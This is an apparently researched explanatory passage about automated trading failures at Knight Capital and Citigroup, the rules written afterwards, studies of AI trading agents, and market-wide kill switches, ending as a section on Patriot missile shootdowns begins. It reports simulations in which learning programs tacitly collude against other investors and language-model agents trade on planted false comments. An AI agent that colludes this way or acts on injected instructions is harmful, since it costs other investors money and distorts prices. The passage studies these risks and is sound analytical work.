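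Better release procedures could also have prevented the accident. The SEC found that a second person checking the release might have caught the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 might have exposed the broken counter. Knight could have deleted the old code at any time after 2003, or given the new function its own flag. These measures take little work, and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for releasing software.

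Each of them guards against a particular mistake, though, and the next accident may begin with a different one. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to the test checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. A limit on the orders leaving the router works whatever the cause of the fault, so it would have been a better response.

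Firms have since become more careful about releases. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, reviewed ten trading firms and found that they introduced algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely, according to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Knight also released its code in phases, over several days. But the new code had no customer orders to handle until 1 August, so the early stages could not reveal what would happen when the flag reached a server without the new code.

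### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader needed to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader's desk, which sells products tied to share indexes, could use a spreadsheet tool to build such orders, but the tool was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. The system had separate fields for the value of the sale and the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket was worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

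The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the basket passed through the bank's systems. Most of the figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader clicked "OK" | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
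| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold, across almost all of the orders | 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The seven orders that the execution system refused had missing data or were for markets closed for the holiday. The other 284 went to an algorithm that sells in small pieces through the day, in proportion to the usual pattern of trading. During the selling, four automatic controls suspended most of these orders, some because messages were going out too fast and some because the price had moved too far.

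One of those controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. It caught only eight orders and should have caught more. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more widely, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident.

The algorithm limited the damage, although nobody had chosen it as a safeguard. It sold about $100 million a minute, so by the time the trader cancelled the order, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. An algorithm that sold as quickly as possible would have left much less time to notice the error.

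Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes and recovered soon afterwards. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks, together fined it £61.6 million.

### Warnings that did not work

The trader checked the size of the basket but relied on a misleading field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed –58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected, so it gave false reassurance, as the light at Three Mile Island had. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

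A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 concerned hard limits and the rest soft limits, and the trader could override all the soft ones with a single button. The warning for the $100 million soft limit on the whole basket should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

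The trader overrode the soft limits without scrolling down. Another pop-up, for final confirmation, showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". So a clear figure on a short screen was not enough either, at least for someone who had already seen what looked like the right number. Psychologists would probably call this automation bias, though a hurried person can also click through a dialog box without reading it properly.

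Citigroup had reason to expect this. In November 2020 a trader on the same type of desk closed a similar pop-up and sent orders with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year the bank's internal auditors reported that managers of its share-trading business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft limits. People get used to dismissing warnings that usually turn out to be harmless, and they have even more reason to dismiss a list of 711 warnings.

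Missing data should also have stopped the order. If a system can't calculate the value of a basket, it can't check the basket against its limits, so the safe response is to refuse the order until the price is available again. This would sometimes delay a good trade, but that seems a small harm compared with letting through a sale of any size unchecked.

ESMA has since advised firms to send soft-limit warnings to monitoring staff as well as to the trader, and to alert those staff when one order sets off many warnings. It also wants firms to record how often each limit triggers. A firm could use those records to identify warnings its traders have stopped reading, but someone would still have to review a sample of the overrides to judge whether the warnings were right.

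### Monitoring staff and the kill switch

Citigroup had two teams watching for trouble while the orders were live, but neither caught the error. Within six seconds the execution system produced 284 alerts, one for every order, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The team that normally handled such alerts was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. The desk covering for it usually monitored clients' orders. Its staff saw the market fall, called other desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

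The other team used separate software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by accident at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's side of the trade. The bank's position should have shown about $1 billion more exposure, but it showed $800 million of net sales, and that figure was rising fast. The trader returned to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. At the average pace of selling, the bank sold about $350 million more in those three and a half minutes.

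Kill switches are supposed to shorten this delay, but someone must first decide to use them. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and shutting down their router, which carried at least 1% of American share trading, would have interrupted customers' orders. They therefore had a reason to look for a smaller fix first, and they spent most of an hour looking for one. A firm can set in advance a level of loss, position or message traffic at which staff must disconnect the system. It can then usually program the system to stop automatically at that level.

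A kill switch also has to cancel the right orders. In May 2021, a year before the basket error, Citigroup's router began sending single-share child orders at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and by 2:45 Citigroup's technicians had cancelled the parent order, which ended all the child orders at once. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders, or about half an hour's worth at that rate.

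The cause resembled Knight's. In January 2021 the business had asked to remove some router checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. Monitoring staff received no warning, because the alerts came from the disabled checks. A hard limit therefore needs regular tests with orders it should reject, because otherwise staff can't tell whether it has stopped working or has had no orders to reject.

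### Limits on one order and limits on the total

Knight had no automatic stop on the router, so the error continued until people found its source. Citigroup's many automatic stops held back more than nine-tenths of the basket, but for the rest the firm relied on a trader to read a warning and refuse to confirm. Neither firm had a hard limit on the total.

Citigroup's $2 billion limit applied to each share in the basket separately, so a basket of 349 shares could in theory reach $698 billion without breaking it. After the accident the bank cut the limit to $250 million per share, which by itself would still allow a basket of $87 billion. More importantly, it added a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, but in nine years the bank had not extended it to Europe, although the desks used the same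 order management system.

The new limit would have rejected the $444 billion basket, but it would not stop a trader who types $580 million instead of $58 million. A hard limit has to be higher than the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, so firms have to rely on soft limits and people to catch errors below that level. They can catch more of these errors by setting limits for each trader or client, or by comparing an order with the share's usual trading volume. Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume if they went directly to an exchange, but not if they went through its algorithms. The FCA found that applying the same block to the algorithms' orders would also have stopped the whole basket.

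ESMA now expects firms to have a control that Knight lacked in 2012: limits on the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders, specifically to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

### Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6

The SEC adopted its main rule on these controls, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size or look like duplicates. A broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

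The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but leaves each firm to decide how large an order may be and how fast a system must stop.

Knight was already subject to the rule when its router failed. Its compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm complied, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He believed it certified the controls themselves, and eight senior employees had signed similar statements in support. Better wording would have made no difference on 1 August. Certification gives a chief executive a reason to ask questions, but its value depends on the quality of the review behind it.

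Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

The EU's equivalent, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is much more detailed. Lawyers call it RTS 6, short for "regulatory technical standard", and it is the same regulation that requires a kill switch. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. RTS 6 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, a maximum number of messages, and a *throttle* on repeated trades. A throttle, which would have suited Knight's problem well, disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until an authorised person switches it back on.

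RTS 6 also requires a firm to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change, including tests with the exchange's systems. ESMA explains that the firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. While the algorithm runs, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk, or an IT department that lacks the authority to challenge a trader, as independent.

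Every year the firm must assess its compliance with RTS 6. The risk management team leads the assessment, internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. Unlike Rule 15c3-5, RTS 6 does not give the chief executive a specific duty.

Citigroup had maximum order values, as RTS 6 requires, but they did not block the dangerous sum because it was spread over hundreds of orders. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority relied largely on broader duties in their own rulebooks, such as the duty to have effective controls that prevent erroneous orders. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, the case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. An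 end-to-end test with an implausibly large basket might have revealed that no system was checking the total.

### Why the United States dropped Regulation AT

Rule 15c3-5 applies to shares and other securities but not to futures, which the CFTC regulates. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). They would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to apply specified controls before a trade. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and hand over their *source code*, the text of their trading programs, without a subpoena.

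The industry objected strongly, above all to the demand for source code, which firms regard as their most valuable secret. Others complained that three layers of similar checks would be redundant and that the benefits did not justify the cost. The CFTC reduced the three layers to two in 2016, but opposition continued, and in June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects the registration and source-code requirements outright, along with detailed lists of controls.

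Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued for broad principles instead, mainly because technology changes faster than rules. The list of controls dated from 2015, and futures trading had since grown by more than half. Exchanges and firms also know their own systems better than a regulator does and can adjust their controls without waiting for a new rule. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, added that they have every incentive to do so, since a runaway program can ruin its owner. He cited FIA surveys that found firms and exchanges had widely adopted such controls since 2010.

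The CFTC's replacement for Reg AT, adopted in December 2020, consists of three principles that apply to exchanges, not trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports that extensive discussions with its members helped shape the principles.

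Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, objected that the principles asked exchanges to do nothing new. The principles were three sentences long and left terms such as "market disruption" undefined. He thought this was bad for the industry too, because a regulator could later interpret a vague principle in an unexpected way. As evidence that voluntary controls were not enough, he cited autumn 2019, when the volume of trading data for Eurodollar futures, a contract on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange tightened its message limits only afterwards. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that parts of Regulation AT had gone too far but wanted to keep its work on risk controls.

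A list of required controls can miss the one that matters, as happened with the maximum value per order at Citigroup, and this supports Tarbert. But the argument from self-interest looks weak, because both firms had the expertise and the incentive to fit the missing control and did not. Knight had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and had lost $7.5 million to a similar failure ten months earlier. Citigroup knew about the right limit and used it in New York. Giving regulators the source code would not have helped much either, since Knight's fault was in old code on one server and a regulator reading its new program would have found nothing wrong.

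A short list of minimum controls, including a hard limit on the total value of orders and an automatic stop, would probably have prevented most of the harm in both cases. The list would not have to set specific figures or require firms to disclose their code, and firms could add to it as their systems changed.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

After the 2022 crash, national supervisors in the EU sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of investment firms (ESMA, 2024). The results came out in July 2025. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but the way they set and managed them varied widely and was not always robust (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). ESMA issued guidance in response to those findings in February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can use it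 when they inspect a firm.

Britain's review, published in August 2025, examined fewer firms more closely. The FCA read the self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money and met some of their staff. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many could block an order before it left the firm's servers. The FCA found more problems with how firms tested, oversaw and assessed their controls. Some firms had no written testing procedures or tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. At some, nobody was clearly responsible for particular controls, or compliance staff understood them too poorly to challenge the traders. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

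The FCA asked two firms for *attestations*, formal commitments to make the required improvements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, regulates brokers in the United States. Its annual report, FINRA (2025), collects notable findings from recent inspections. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some brokers had set unreasonable credit and capital limits under Rule 15c3-5 and had not documented why they considered them reasonable. Fifteen years after the rule's adoption, inspectors were still finding limits set at the wrong level, as Citigroup's had been. Because the report is a selection of notable findings, it can't show how common this is.

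The European and British results are encouraging evidence that firms have controls, but much weaker evidence that the controls would stop a serious error. Questionnaires and self-assessments depend on what firms know about themselves, and Knight's compliance staff had also reported that their controls were in order. Neither ESMA nor the FCA published figures on how many bad orders the controls had blocked or missed. ESMA now expects each firm to count how often its limits trigger. If supervisors collected those counts and records of the errors that got through, they could compare firms and see which limits are set too high.

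## AI agents that trade

Programmers wrote the rules that Knight's router and Citigroup's selling algorithm followed, so investigators could find the fault by reading the code. Some newer trading programs have no such rules to read. One kind uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it learns by trial and error which trades make money. Another kind sends written instructions to a *large language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, and turns the text it returns into buy and sell orders. Developers call either kind an *AI agent* if it takes a series of actions on its own.

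An agent that sets the price or size of an order falls within the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, so its firm still needs hard limits and a kill switch. Those controls catch orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. They do little to stop an ordinary-looking order sent for a bad reason, or similar orders sent by many firms' agents at once.

### Learned and prompted behaviour

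A fixed algorithm that sells 9% of trading volume does the same thing whenever it gets the same data, and its programmers can test it just above and just below each threshold in the code. A language-model agent has no such thresholds. Its behaviour depends on its training, its written instructions (the *prompt*), the news and prices that the firm adds to the prompt, and often a random element in how it picks words. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss the one that produces a strange trade.

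In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models colour-coded private tips about an asset. The models mostly traded sensibly when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the prompt reversed the colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the change. A firm that had tested the older model only with the usual colours would have missed this failure.

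Many firms can build their trading agents on the same language model. A flaw in that model could reach every firm that uses it, whereas the fault at Knight Capital affected only Knight's own servers. An update from the model's developer could also change all the firms' agents on the same day.

### Use in late 2026

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

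In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in this view, as companies that sell or adopt AI do in the opposite one. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise caution about banks' claims because AI adoption has no clear definition and there is no good way to measure the return on it.

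Partial use is easier to find. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) notes that agent features are becoming common in the software that professionals use to manage their work. For *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviewed a senior manager at the investment firm Acadian about AI that executes trades under human oversight. Language models usually take seconds to answer, so an agent is more likely to decide what to buy and leave the execution to a conventional algorithm than to compete in trading races that last microseconds.

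Crypto traders and small investors may adopt AI agents faster than the banks. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), one chief executive says that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, also has AI agents, but Advisor Perspectives doubts that they will make its customers richer (*Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market*, 2026).

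With so few agents trading on their own in the main markets, almost all the evidence about their behaviour comes from simulations.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Investors *herd* when they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. Herding can push prices far from what an asset is worth, and regulators worry that AI agents will herd more. Hansen and Lee tested this by running language models through an experiment originally done with 32 finance professionals in London.

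The experiment uses an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Its price starts at 50. Eight traders take turns, and each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They can also see the price and all earlier trades. The price rises after someone buys and falls after someone sells.

Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Llama 3 70B (released in April 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Amazon Nova Pro (December 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signals and traded based on other people's actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

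The models acted independently partly because they ignored useful evidence. In one version, the price adjusts slowly because the dealer who sets it does not know whether the traders have real information. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. Both buyers probably had good signals, so a third trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at about 69 and buy. Most of the models used only their own signal, which alone implies a value of 30, and sold. Herding was the best choice in over a third of the decisions in this version, but the models never herded.

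Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the models when herding would be profitable. In the slow-price version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A more general prompt, which described a professional trained to maximise the firm's profits, changed the models' behaviour little.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that how much agents herd depends on their instructions, which the operator writes. The low rate of herding in the Federal Reserve's experiment is therefore a default that a firm can change, and the higher profits give it a reason to try. A firm would find this harder than Hansen and Lee did, because they knew from theory when herding would be profitable, which a real trader does not. The paper also argues that rational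 herding adds as much to the risk of extreme losses as irrational herding does.

### A run on a fund

Agents can also cause trouble by withdrawing money together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put AI investors into a simulated fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1 straight away, but the fund must sell 1.25 of assets to pay it. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

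2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 people do, and only 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. Below 0.5 everyone should withdraw, and above 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of investor. One used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning from 1989. The program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation. After every round, it moves the score of the action it chose towards the payoff it received. It mostly picks the highest-scoring action but sometimes tries another at random. The other was DeepSeek R1-0528, a language model released in May 2025.

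After 500,000 rounds, the learning programs all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. The 30 copies of DeepSeek made different choices in the middle range, although they had the same prompt and Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change its reasoning. Some copies based their decisions on the other investors staying, and others on the worst case. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee the same trades, at least when a problem has more than one defensible answer.

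When the fund can fail, investors who stay get nothing with probability 1 − *θ* and a larger payoff otherwise, so their average payoff is the same as before. DeepSeek's choices hardly changed in this version, but the learning programs withdrew far too often, even from strong funds.

Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each failure cuts a program's score for staying by a tenth, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 for withdrawing. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but over hundreds of thousands of rounds it will happen. The program then withdraws and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct the score. Psychologists and economists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

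A regulator who wants to predict how AI will behave in a panic therefore needs to know what kind of AI it is. The results for language models come from a single model, though, and a different one might split in other places or not at all.

### Correlated errors in more capable models

If agents make unrelated mistakes, their bad trades tend to cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when the mistakes are related. They separated each agent's trading into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainder has variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ* between agents, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

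(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, *ρσ*², which sets a floor on the variance. In the data, *σ*² was 0.021 and *ρσ*² was 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly one half. A hundred uncorrelated agents would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002, but a hundred agents with this correlation would leave it at 0.0101.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios to see whether the correlation grows with ability, though their appendix lists eight models. They measured ability by MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, and by a rating based on people's votes comparing chatbots' answers.

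| Model | Released | Exam score | Rating from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 34.7% | 1118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | February 2025 | 72.4% | 1330 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 75.2% | 1276 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 83.2% | 1412 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 77.2% | 1333 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 80.0% | 1378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 88.0% | 1467 |
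| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 35.6% | 1406 |

On both measures of ability, pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several suppliers would not remove the main source of risk.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. At most four pairs consisted of models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a company effect. Weaker models may also have seemed less alike only because their answers were more random. The risk depends on correlation multiplied by variance, but the experiment shows only that correlation rises with ability.

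Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed language-model agents with *noise traders*, which buy and sell at random. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them made the price follow the true value more closely.

False information reversed the result. In every round, every agent received eight comments saying that the fair value it was shown was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at 92 to 96, and so sell at 100 when it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, although it was the most capable of the three models tested. The figure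 was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

The test was close to a worst case. The comments were more like planted instructions than ordinary rumours, because they also told the agents to trade on the lower value. No agent had another source of news. Even so, the test showed a danger that no firm could find by examining its own agent, since each agent looked reliable when its information was accurate.

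### How trading programs learn to collude

Trading programs that learn by trial and error can end up cooperating against everyone else in the market without exchanging messages. To see why they would gain from this, suppose two programs both know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1. Both pay the final price for all their shares.

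| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $7 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

Each program earns more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does, so competition leads to the bottom row. Both would earn more in the top row, but they would end up there only if each had some reason not to take the extra $2,000.

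Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning programs can discover such a reason. In their simulation, two programs receive the asset's true value in each round, along with the previous round's price and value. At first they try orders of all sizes. In a calm market, an unusual price in the last round usually means that the other program traded heavily, and each program learns to respond by trading heavily itself. A program that places a large order gains at once but earns less in the next round or two, so its score for large orders falls, and both programs settle on small ones. In the example above, cheating gains $2,000, and two rounds of retaliation cost about $3,700 if each round counts for 95% as much as the one before.

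Across 1,000 runs in a calm market, the programs made about 10% more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with two tests. The programs did not react to a small price disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for a round, less aggressively in the next, and then went back to small orders. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

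In a noisy market, a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did, so retaliation can't work. The programs still made extra profits because of the hot stove effect. After an unlucky loss on a large order, a program stops placing large orders for good, but after a lucky gain it keeps placing them until their score falls back to a realistic level. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

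Other investors pay for these profits. The market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price, and prices carry less information about what the asset is worth.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion", asking "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" This is a reasonable objection to calling the programs' owners wrongdoers, but the harm to other investors is the same whatever we call it. Brown's objection also shows why regulators may struggle to respond. They detect human collusion by looking for communication or shared intent, and here there is neither, as Goldstein (2026) pointed out to central bankers. Hard limits would not help, because the programs collude by placing smaller orders, and nobody can hide past prices in a public market.

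A better reason for doubt is that the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one decision a second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years, and real markets would change long before the programs settled. The programs also used identical settings and trained against each other, whereas rival firms train their programs separately.

Newer work weakens the objection about time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, since revised) cites a 2026 study of shops' prices, not trading, in which a more modern learning method reached prices above the competitive level far sooner than Q-learning. Goldstein also described later simulations in which programs that plan ahead learned to buy together until the price formed a bubble, then sold together, causing a sudden fall. That would be a more serious problem for regulators than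 a 10% gain in profits, but nobody has yet shown that it happens outside a simulation.

### What central banks are doing

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the finance ministry for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called for stress tests designed around AI. The Bank set out its programme of work in a letter to the committee on 1 April.

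Breeden went further in June, saying that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis, and that the authorities should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do. She suggested exploring several possible safeguards, including agents whose goals take account of the public interest, and something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

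Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". It may be realistic for a fund that changes its holdings once a week, but much less so for an agent that places hundreds of orders a day. The case of Citigroup's trader also shows that a click of approval can be a weak safeguard.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare fund managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still in progress when the BIS last reported on it in June, so it could not yet settle the disagreement between the experiments on how alike such agents are.

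The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, opened a consultation on 10 June about sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Shared practices would help because the same few models are sold in many countries. But advice to individual firms on using AI well cannot by itself prevent the failure that Ross and colleagues simulated, in which every firm's agent works as intended until they all read the same false story.

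### Would a market-wide kill switch work?

Someone would have to trigger the switch. An exchange can act within seconds and already has the power to cancel its members' orders, but it sees only its own market. A regulator could order a halt everywhere, but it would need time to work out what was happening, and the steep part of the Flash Crash lasted under five minutes. The company that supplies a language model could cut off all its customers at once. However, it can't see their orders, may be in another country, and has no control over models that firms have downloaded to their own computers. An automatic trigger would be faster than any of these, and existing circuit breakers provide one based on prices.

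A switch that stops only faulty agents would also need a way to identify them. EU firms must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but the rule does not require them to identify the language model that the algorithm uses. Ross and colleagues suggest regulators could require firms to disclose where their models come from. If each order carried the model's name and version, an exchange could see whether most of the selling came from users of one model.

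A regulator that saw the agents selling together still could not tell whether they were wrong to sell. In the simulation, agents sold together when they read false comments, and they would also have sold together if the asset's value had really fallen from 120 to 90. Ross and colleagues could tell the difference because they had set the true value themselves. In a real crisis, a regulator would have to guess. If it stopped agents that were right to sell, it would remove the traders whose orders were moving the price toward its true value.

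The hardest part of stopping trading agents is dealing with their open positions. Suppose that agents hold $10 billion of shares, partly bought with borrowed money, when the switch stops them. If the switch blocks all their orders, their firms cannot sell to repay lenders or limit their losses. If it allows only orders that reduce positions, the agents with shares can sell, but agents that might have bought those shares cannot buy them. If employees take over, they have to manage holdings that they did not choose and may not understand. Any of these options could deepen a fall in prices. Other investors who expect the switch to be used might also sell early, as in the magnet effect.

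Firms could prepare for this by giving each agent a safe state that doesn't depend on a language model. A simple algorithm might take over the agent's positions, keep its hedges in place and sell slowly, with a minimum price and a fixed limit on how much it sells per minute. Regulators could test the arrangement in a simulation like Project Logos by cutting off some of the agents halfway through a run.

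An ordinary circuit breaker stops all trading, so nobody has to identify the faulty agents first. Labels on orders would be more useful once trading has paused. Exchanges could then check whether one model was behind most of the selling, ask its users what their agents had been reading, and restrict those agents when the market reopens. A fifteen-minute pause is short for this work, but it gives exchanges more time than they would have while prices were still falling.

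## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: people supervising a fast weapon

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them without further human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. These shootdowns are among the best-documented failures of people supervising a weapon that picks its own targets, a task that crews of armed drones also face.

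### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches a screen. The software follows each object as a *track* and classifies it by its flight path and by whether it answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. The battery sends this coded signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

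In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. He describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the operator is only on the loop, and Patriot will fire if the crew hesitates too long to stop it.

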